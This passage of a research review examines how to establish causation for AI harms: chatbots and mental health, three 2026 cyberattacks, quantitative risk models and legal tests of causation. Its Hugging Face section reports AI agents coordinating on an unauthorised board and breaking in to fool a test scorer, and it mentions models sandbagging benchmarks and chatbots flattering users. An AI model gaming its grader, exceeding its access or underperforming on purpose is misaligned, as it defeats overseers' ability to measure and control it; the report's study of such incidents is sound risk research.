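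These studies suggest that ordinary AI use has little effect on the average adult's depression over a few months and slightly increases loneliness, but they can't rule out serious harm to a few people. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism in which heavy use, a user's existing vulnerability, and a chatbot's flattery and false statements together reinforce delusions. The mechanism is plausible and implies that harm will be concentrated in a small group. If depression scores rose by 10 points in one user in a thousand, the average would rise by only 0.01 points, far too little to detect in a study whose interval is 1.5 points wide.

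Researchers could look for this group by starting with a specific exposure. The review of adolescent mental health describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 percent reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure relies on the teenagers' memory and does not show what happened next. If it is even roughly right, researchers could find plenty of these teenagers to follow and compare with others who were equally distressed beforehand.

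### Cyberattacks in which AI played different parts

"AI was involved" can mean that AI agents carried out an attack, that the victim was using an AI tool, or that AI found the flaw. Three cases from 2026 show why investigators need a different comparison for each kind of involvement.

AI agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. There is little doubt about actual causation, because this attack would not have happened without the agents.

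It is much harder to say how likely agents are to do this again. About 58 percent of the agents on the message board took part, but those participants were fewer than 4 percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. Neither figure reliably estimates the probability that it will happen in the next test. The 700 agents read one another's messages, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model, so they are closer to one observation than to 700.

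The reason for their behaviour is also uncertain. Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 percent. This suggests that impossible tasks helped cause the attack, and an experiment could test this by giving the same agents only solvable tasks. But OpenAI had deactivated the main model and METR could not query it. The agreed scope of METR's investigation also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

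Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, after an internal alert. Without that alert, the break-in might still be publicly attributed to unknown hackers.

Human attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Experts dispute how much difference AI made. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that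 Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

If Segal is right, the theft would have happened even if the attackers had no AI models. It might not have happened if Binance hadn't had the tool, though the attackers had months to look for another way in and might have found one. To find out, investigators would need to know which other routes the attackers tried and why those failed. If a database entry records only that the theft involved AI, readers would take it as evidence about attackers' use of models, which may be a mistake.

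AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, before any attack took place. Security researchers discovered two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

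Whether AI raised or lowered the risk depends on when someone would otherwise have found the flaws. The audits probably prevented a great deal of harm if criminals were about to find the flaws, but if nobody would have noticed them for another ten years, the audits created a danger that site owners had to rush to contain. Five days without a reported mass attack can't show which is true, partly because the precautions may have worked, and an attack that a patch prevents leaves no victim or incident report.

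### Data that could support causal conclusions

A chatbot company could help establish whether a safety update reduces real-world harm by releasing it to a random half of its users first. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 changes reduced undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it did not report whether fewer users harmed themselves. Suppose it gave the next such update to half of its 1.2 billion users, chosen at random, four weeks before the other half. At the global rate, about 4,100 people in each half would die by suicide in those weeks. By the power formula used earlier for trials of attackers, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 6 percent in suicide deaths. With a year's delay, the comparison could detect a change of 1.7 percent, but nobody should withhold a promising safeguard for that long.

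Outcome data is hard to obtain because the company's records show who received the update but not who died, and deaths are recorded in national registers that don't show who received it. An independent body would have to link the two without exposing anyone's conversations. Researchers could also use the linked records for a case-control study, comparing the conversations of people who died with those of similar users who were just as distressed some months earlier but survived.

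For cyberattacks, the most useful addition would be data on the cases that nobody now records. For every serious break-in, investigators could record whether they found signs of AI use, and they could count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Decoy servers like the ones in the PHP case help fill this gap because they record attacks regardless of press coverage. A rise in attacks on decoys after a model's release would still need a comparison, for example with attacks that the model can't assist.

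Incidents caused by AI agents need different evidence because investigators can run the agent again. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an article in The Decoder, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing particular parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This would be a controlled experiment on the cause of the incident, which is not possible in investigations of human crimes.

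## Estimating risk through the steps from capability to harm

Nobody can count past cases of a catastrophe that has never happened, so any claim that AI makes one more likely has to rest on a risk model, which describes the steps from a capability to a harm and gives each step a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this engineering method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which split a possible accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Reactor components are well understood, but nobody has comparable data on people who might ask a chatbot for help with an attack.

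*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model. Researchers also have to estimate the other inputs, such as the number of attackers and the damage each successful attack would do.

### From a scenario to a range of estimates

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the organisation SaferAI in December 2025, describes a way to make those estimates. The researchers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, too many to model. They keep the plausible ones, mostly those with historical precedents, so the method may miss an entirely new kind of attack.

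The risk estimate for each scenario has four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The probability of success is broken down further by the steps of the attack. Narrow steps are easier to match with tests of AI models. But if the steps are too narrow, each expert may imagine a different attack, and their combined answers may not describe any real one.

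The researchers next estimate the baseline from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one expert.

To estimate what AI adds, the researchers need an indicator, a measurable property of a model that bears on the attack. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The benchmark must be relevant to the attack, accepted by other researchers, and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks. The researchers rank these tasks by difficulty and select about five.

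Experts then judge what each level of ability would mean for an attacker. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually. This procedure is a version of the Delphi method, a common way to collect expert opinion. It produces a table that converts benchmark scores into probabilities based entirely on the experts' judgement.

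The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation, which combines the uncertain estimates by drawing from them at random many times. Suppose an expert thinks that one step succeeds between 10 and 30 percent of the time and the next between 20 and 60 percent. One draw might be 15 and 50 percent, which gives a 7.5 percent chance that both steps succeed. Another might be 28 and 35 percent, which gives 9.8 percent. After many draws, the researchers can report a range for the expected annual damage. The range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much damage varies from year to year. The researchers warn that the result probably understates the total damage if rare disasters cause most of it.

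### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators are Cybench, a set of 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It required about 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

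With the best AI of late 2025, estimated annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. It was below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the decrease seems to be an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change.

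Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the humans were right, the results for the other scenarios may be far too low. But the human experts also made some odd judgements. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same figure however capable the AI was.

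The researchers suggest using the numbers to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Even comparisons require care, because the phishing result depends on simulated experts and neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people.

The indicators also become less useful as models improve. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best model in their analysis solved 55 percent of Cybench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score was about 93 percent by July 2026. It rejects the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish the best models, and favours a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model had completed that attack before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. Experts must judge what each new indicator's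 scores mean for real attacks.

### A chain of four steps

Suppose the attack in the running example has four steps, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A new AI model doubles an attacker's chance of working out a method, helps the attacker carry it out, and increases the number of attempts by 50%.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the materials | 0.5 | 0.5 |
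| Work out a method | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Carry it out | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Get past the defences | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole attack | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected successes per year | 10 | 42 |

The probability for the whole attack is the product of the four steps:

Without the model: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With the model: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.0028

If each success does the same damage, expected harm is 2.8 × 1.5 = 4.2 times the baseline. The model earlier in the running example, with a success rate of 0.0014, helps only with carrying out the method and attracts no extra attempts.

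The cybersecurity study divides an increase like this 4.2-fold one among its causes by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln 2 + ln 1.4 + ln 1.5 = ln 4.2

By this measure, better methods account for about 48 percent of the increase, extra attempts for 28 percent, and better execution for 23 percent.

For a catastrophe, the probability of even one success may matter more than the expected number. If only 20 people a year attempted the attack without the model and 30 with it, the probability of at least one success would be

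Without the model: 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2.0 percent

With the model: 1 − 0.9972³⁰ = 8.1 percent

### When AI cannot help with a step

If AI can't help anyone obtain the materials or get past the defences, then even an AI that made the other two steps certain could raise the success rate to at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This limit is still 50 times the baseline.

The limit is more reassuring when the hardest steps are ones the adviser cannot make easier. The same baseline of 0.001 could come from probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.005, where nearly all the difficulty is in getting past the defences. A perfect adviser could then raise the success rate only to 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025, or 2.5 times the baseline. But the limit applies to each attempt, so it does not rule out an increase in the number of attempts.

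Anterola and colleagues describe biological attacks as closer to this second case. In their analysis, AI already helps a lot with information and planning, while the remaining barriers are mostly physical or depend on practical skill. Large gains in planning may therefore add little to the overall risk. But they consider this reassurance temporary, because laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may weaken the other barriers. No test covers delivery of a weapon, though that is the test they would most need.

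### One cause behind two steps

Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability takes account of who has got that far. Suppose researchers estimate the last two steps separately, and find that 10 percent of all attackers could carry out the method and 10 percent could get past the defences. They multiply these and get 1 percent for both. But suppose that both steps depend on skill. One attacker in ten is skilled and has a 55 percent chance at each step, while the others have a 5 percent chance. The average for each step is still 10 percent, but the probability of completing both is

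(0.1 × 0.55²) + (0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.0325

This is more than three times the researchers' figure. The people who complete one step are mostly skilled, so they are much more likely than average to complete the next.

The effect of AI assistance also depends on the skill of the attackers it helps. Suppose a model raises attackers' average probability of carrying out the method from 10 to 14 percent. Multiplying the average probabilities for the two steps would give a 40 percent rise in successful attacks. If the model helps only unskilled attackers, the probability of completing both steps rises from 0.0325 to 0.0345, or about 6 percent, because most of the people it helps then fail to get past the defences. If it helps only skilled attackers, the probability rises to 0.0545, or 68 percent. The same average uplift in a trial could therefore have very different effects on real attacks.

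The SaferAI researchers reduce this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the one before. These are the right probabilities to ask for, but they are hard to estimate by intuition. A model could also include attackers' skill explicitly, as a common cause of both steps, though this means estimating more quantities. Most current models assume that the quantities they use are uncorrelated, although Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45.

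AI itself can be a common cause, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose experts think that, for each of two steps, AI is equally likely to double the success rate or leave it unchanged. If the two effects are independent, there is a 25 percent chance that the risk quadruples. If they always occur together, the chance is 50 percent. The expected increase changes much less, from a factor of 2.25 to 2.5, so reporting only the average would hide most of the difference.

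*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that if a benchmark understates what a model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately does badly, every estimate based on that benchmark may be too low.

### Attackers switch and defenders adapt

Attackers may have more than one way to complete a step. If there are two independent ways past the defences, each with a 10 percent chance, and an attacker can try both, the probability that at least one works is

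1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

The chance of getting past the defences nearly doubles, and so does the chance of a successful attack. If the second way is usable only with AI, expected successes rise from 10 to about 80 a year, instead of 42. Anterola and colleagues warn of this mistake in biological risk models that treat acquiring or delivering a weapon as a single obstacle, although an attacker might have several options. The formula doesn't apply if trying one way rules out the other, for example because the first failure alerts the police.

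Substitution also weakens safeguards. If defenders close one of the two ways completely, an attacker's chance of getting past the defenders falls only from 19 to 10 percent.

Switching can also make a risk model's total too high. The extra 5,000 attempts in the four-step example may come from people who would otherwise have committed another crime. A model of this attack alone would count the new harm without subtracting the harm these people no longer do elsewhere.

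Defenders also respond. If they use AI to cut the attackers' chance of getting past them from 10 to 5 percent, expected successes fall from 42 to 21. To bring expected successes back to 10, they would have to cut that chance to about 2.4 percent.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks if defenders gained nothing from AI. About $49.7 billion of that comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, where they think AI defences are most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. These figures are illustrative and depend on the researchers' own assumptions, including a baseline of $500 billion a year that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

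*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves out defenders' reactions because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true at first but is less likely to hold for a whole year. Jackson and colleagues suggest researchers update their models often or simulate the contest between attackers and defenders. Simulation would be more realistic but requires guesses about how each side reacts.

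### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most direct attempt in biology to link a measured step to a catastrophe. It surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no significant difference to novices' success at three core tasks.

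The forecasters' median prediction was that AI would raise the laboratory success rate from 12 to 27 percent, but the actual rates were 6.6 percent without AI and 5.2 percent with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 percent without AI and 16 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, although they knew most about the laboratory work. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

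The institute also asked for the probability that humans would, deliberately or by accident, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change makes sense because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. Forecasters also expected AI to improve. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7 percent in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in a repeat in 2030.

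The forecasters then considered what they would think if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, with 25 percent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, which the institute describes as a doubling. A simple calculation shows how the risk could double when novices' success rises fivefold. If a quarter of the risk came from people whose success depended on these skills, and that quarter grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would be

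0.75 + (5 × 0.25) = 2 times as large

The remaining three quarters could include accidents in professional laboratories, which the institute's definition covers. But the forecasters may not have reasoned this way. They estimated the risk given that a trial finds a fivefold uplift, which is different from the effect of giving novices that uplift. Pearl describes this as the difference between seeing a variable's value and setting it. Such a trial result would also be a sign that AI had become more useful to experts, for example, and part of the forecast increase may reflect that.

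The forecasters' estimates were much closer together in the second survey. The trial may have settled some of their disagreements, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can move towards a group's opinion without becoming more accurate.

### Are the numbers only opinions?

A sceptic could object that these calculations are only opinions expressed as numbers, and there is plenty of evidence for that objection. The wet-lab trial offered a rare check on expert estimates of one step, and most of those estimates were far too high. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody has observed the number of sophisticated attempts, their success rate or the harm they would do. They therefore declined to estimate expected casualties, although they had used the same method to produce a figure for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed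 model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

Small errors also multiply. If the estimate for each of four steps is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the estimate for the whole attack is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If the four estimates are all too high or all too low, the overall estimate is wrong by a factor of 16. Monte Carlo simulation can show the resulting uncertainty, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

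The usual reply is that people who refuse to give numbers make the same assumptions without stating them. Suppose a developer's safety committee says the company's AI model adds little risk because attackers still can't get past the defences. The committee has assumed that this step is very hard, that AI will not make it easier, and that few additional people will try. If it wrote down a probability of 1 percent for that step, a security expert who thinks it is 10 percent could object, and the two sides could test the defences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about claims that use words like "significantly", which are hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears in the yearly figures, its makers have reason to revise it.

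That reply argues convincingly for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the final number is accurate. Yearly damage figures also don't help with a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers can still check parts of the chain. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials, and testing how much the final estimate changes when each assumption is varied.

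Some of a risk model's results are also more trustworthy than others. In the four-step example, the 4.2-fold increase doesn't depend on how hard it is to obtain the materials or get past the defences, as long as AI leaves those steps unchanged. If the true chance of getting past the defences is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, expected successes with AI fall from 42 to 4.2 and the baseline falls from 10 to 1, so the ratio stays the same. A risk model may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether AI makes an attack more likely, or which safeguard would help most, even when its estimate of the total harm is poor. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the safeguards in the same order. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same few experts.

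Deciding whether a risk is tolerable requires the absolute number, which is the least certain result, so someone has to choose which part of the range to use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes using the upper end to err on the side of caution, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. If the experts' estimates of the annual probability of a catastrophe range from 0.005 to 1 percent, the upper end is 200 times the lower end, and running more simulations would not settle which to use.

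## Deciding whether AI caused one particular harm

A risk model can estimate how many extra attacks to expect in a year, but a hospital that lost its records or a parent whose child died needs to know whether AI caused that particular harm. Benjamin and Seck explain that this is a question of actual causation, which lawyers call specific causation.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

The natural test, whether the harm would have happened without the AI, can miss a real cause when something else would have produced the same harm. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would have killed him. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup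 can. Similarly, suppose an attacker wipes a hospital's records with code that a model wrote, while an accomplice has other code ready to run ten minutes later. The model's code destroyed the records, even though the hospital would have lost them without it.

In overdetermination, two causes operate together and either alone would have caused the harm. Suppose two AI agents from different developers manage the same servers and, at the same moment, both send a command that deletes a company's only copy of its accounts. Each developer can truthfully say that the accounts would have been lost even without its agent, but if that excuses both, then nobody caused the loss.

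A cause can also lower the probability of its effect. Suppose an attacker could hire an expert with a 50 percent chance of breaking in, but saves money by using a model with a 10 percent chance, and the model's code works. Using the model made a break-in less likely, yet it caused the one that occurred. Similarly, a chatbot that lowered its users' average risk of suicide could still cause one user's death by describing a method. Evidence about the average effect therefore can neither establish nor rule out causation in an individual case.

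In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, which handles these cases better. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were all present. These sets are much like Mackie's, or the sufficient causes that Rothman and Greenland draw as pies.

In the deleted-accounts case, one agent's command, its access to the servers and the lack of a backup were together enough to cause the loss. The access and the lack of a backup would not have been enough without the command. The same is true of the other agent's command, so both commands are causes. In the hospital case, the model's code belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to cause the harm, but the accomplice's code does not, because nobody ran it. The test also handles the case of the attacker who chose the cheaper option, because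 it doesn't depend on whether the model raised or lowered the chance of success.

The test is hard to apply to suicide, because nobody can list a set of conditions that guarantees one. It also treats too many things as causes, including the hospital's electricity supply, which was necessary for the attack. And a court has to know what happened before it can apply the test, but the parties may disagree about whether the attacker used the model's code.

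### Proof on the balance of probabilities

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the but-for test. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the conduct more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50 percent.

Sometimes the only evidence is a statistic about a group. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, a post on a lawyer's blog, imagines a population in which researchers expected 100 cases of a disease and found 200. Half of the cases are in excess of the expected number, so attributing any one of them to the exposure is no better than flipping a coin. With more than 200 cases, the odds favour the claimant. In symbols, if RR is the risk ratio, the excess fraction is

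(RR − 1) ÷ RR,

which is above one half only if RR is above 2.

Some American courts have adopted a doubled risk as the test for whether an exposure caused a particular person's harm. Tortini (2011) quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a risk ratio above two met the plaintiff's burden of proof. Tortini also reports that a federal appeals court held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubled risk. Other courts have resisted the test, including an appeals court in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident litigation, which rejected a trial court's analysis based on the dose that would double the risk.

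In the running example, if the victims of all 14 successful attacks sued the developer, each could show a risk ratio of 1.4, which gives a 29 percent probability of causation. Under the rule, all of them would lose, even though four of the attacks would not have succeeded without the model.

Evidence about the individual can change the result. In the running example with ten expert attackers and 9,990 novices, the probability that a successful attacker had needed the model was 10 percent for an expert and at least 75 percent for a novice. A victim who could prove that the attacker was a novice would win. AI cases often have better evidence about the individual than radiation or vaccine cases, because a chat log may show what the attacker asked, how the model responded and what the attacker did next.

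### Why the excess fraction can understate the probability

Greenland and Robins object that the excess fraction is not the probability of causation. They imagine that a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation from a weapons test and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have, so the excess fraction is 6 ÷ 24, or 25 percent.

Suppose the radiation gave six soldiers a cancerous mutation and did nothing to anyone else. It caused six of the 24 cases, so 25 percent is the right probability. Now suppose it made every case of leukaemia start five years early. Without the radiation, six of the cases would have begun after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would have begun later within them. The radiation would still have added six cases to the 20-year count, but it would have harmed all 24 soldiers. More data of the same kind could not show which of these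 happened.

In another example, exposure halves everyone's remaining life. If the death rate without exposure is constant, exposure exactly doubles it, so the doubling rule gives each person a 50 percent probability that exposure caused their death. That is just too low to win a lawsuit, even though exposure shortened every life.

Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, calls equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation one of the most common errors that experts make in court, and says it has entered legal precedents and legislation. The error matters for AI because a chatbot might bring forward a death that would otherwise have come later in the same year. The yearly total of deaths would not change, even though the chatbot had caused someone to die months earlier.

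Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after exposure. This could reveal some of the cases that exposure brought forward, but not in the example of the halved lives, where the ratio of death rates is 2 in every period.

Tortini's *Contra Parascandola’s Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* makes a stronger reply, that the objection "proves too much to help plaintiffs" who rely on evidence of increased risk. In the running example, without further assumptions, the probability that a successful attacker needed the model could be anywhere from 29 to 100 percent. A claimant can't use that evidence to prove the probability is above 50 percent, and a developer can't use it to prove the probability is below 50 percent, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

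### Paying in proportion to the probability

Another response is to drop the all-or-nothing threshold at 50 percent. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal by US senator Orrin Hatch to pay every exposed person who falls ill a share of the full damages equal to the attributable fraction. The table applies this proposal to the running example, assuming each victim loses $1 million, and to a more dangerous model that raises the number of successes from 10 to 21.

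| | 14 successes | 21 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Excess successes | 4 | 11 |
| Excess fraction | 29% | 52% |
| Developer pays under the doubling rule | $0 | $21 million |
| Developer pays in proportion | $4 million | $11 million |

Under the doubling rule, the developer pays nothing for the less dangerous model and nearly twice the extra harm for the more dangerous one. Proportional damages match the extra harm in both cases, which gives the developer a better incentive to reduce it, but they give each victim the wrong amount. In the running example, each victim receives about $286,000, including ten whose attackers would have succeeded without the model. The four who each lost $1 million because of the model are left more than $700,000 short.

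The proposal also requires someone to choose a fraction. If the model helped all 14 attackers succeed sooner, the victims could argue that the developer owes each of them something, and the excess fraction would be too low. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring how much time people lost. Lost time is easier to estimate for a group than for one person.

Payments can also add up to more than the loss. Suppose that, of 12 break-ins, three needed only a model's help, two needed only a software company's unpatched flaw, six needed both, and one needed neither. The model was necessary for nine of the 12 and the flaw for eight. If the model's developer and the software company each pay their own fraction, the victims receive 142 percent of what they lost. Greenland and Robins solve this by dividing responsibility for the joint cases. With an equal split, the developer pays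 50 percent and the software company 42 percent. Choosing the split is a legal decision, because all six joint break-ins needed both causes. They note that in practice, smokers with lung cancer who had also worked with asbestos usually recovered everything from the party responsible for the asbestos.

### The UK statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers with government backing, coordinated a legal statement on non-deliberate AI harms under English private law. The final version came out on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but in *FutureProof* (2026) Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges, who have decided few AI cases so far.

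The taskforce concludes that the but-for test will usually work. It can fail when an AI system is too opaque, or the records too poor, to establish what would have happened otherwise. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes two ways the statement addresses this problem. A court can view the claimant's evidence more favourably if the defendant failed to keep relevant information, and experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards.

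Simulations could be strong evidence. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files, and the customer blames the lack of a confirmation step. Experts rerun the task 1,000 times without the step and 1,000 times with it. The agent deletes the files 300 times without the step and 30 times with it, so the risk ratio is 10 and the excess fraction is 90 percent. Such a test works only if the developer still has the model that deleted the files and the experts can recreate the original conditions.

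For cases where proof is impossible, the taskforce points to *Fairchild*, a 2002 decision about workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its breach of duty had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue that they should. In 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's damages to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon reversed that for mesothelioma.

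A different principle applies when a defendant is known to have contributed to the damage itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that several wrongdoers may contribute to one harm even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant may then need to prove only that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage". The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply this principle to AI.

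*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises an example in which two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by AI, discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The example needs a third plant to show harm that no single plant was necessary or sufficient to cause. If the threshold is 75 tonnes and each of two plants discharges 40, both are necessary, and the but-for test identifies them as causes. If each discharges 80, either is sufficient. With three plants at 40 tonnes each, any two would cross the threshold, so none is necessary or sufficient. Three AI trading systems whose combined sales crash a market could present the same problem.

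Neither principle would clearly help the 14 victims in the running example. They could not rely on material contribution to damage, because their statistics don't show that the model contributed to any particular attack. The model raised the risk by 40 percent, but a court would have to extend *Fairchild* to cover them unless they had suffered physical injuries and could show that better proof was impossible.

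### What American courts have decided

American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have produced many allegations but little law on causation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that she was not yet willing to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and cites her decision as one that treated a whole chatbot as a product. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, which left causation undecided.

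In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide in 2025. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his misuse of the product. Both accounts are claims rather than findings, as are the allegations in the suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026.

The closest thing to a verdict on AI harm comes from a social media case. Hilbert reports that the first case of its kind to reach a jury, against Meta and Google, ended in compensatory and punitive damages. Compensatory damages require proof of causation, so the jury must have accepted that the design of these products harmed the plaintiff. A jury can evidently find causation even when a mental health harm has many possible causes, though a chatbot is a different product from an endless feed of videos.

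A more recent suit involves a simpler causal claim. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. If the allegation is true, the court would need to know what she would have done without the schedule. She might have asked a doctor, kept taking the full dose, or stopped on her own.

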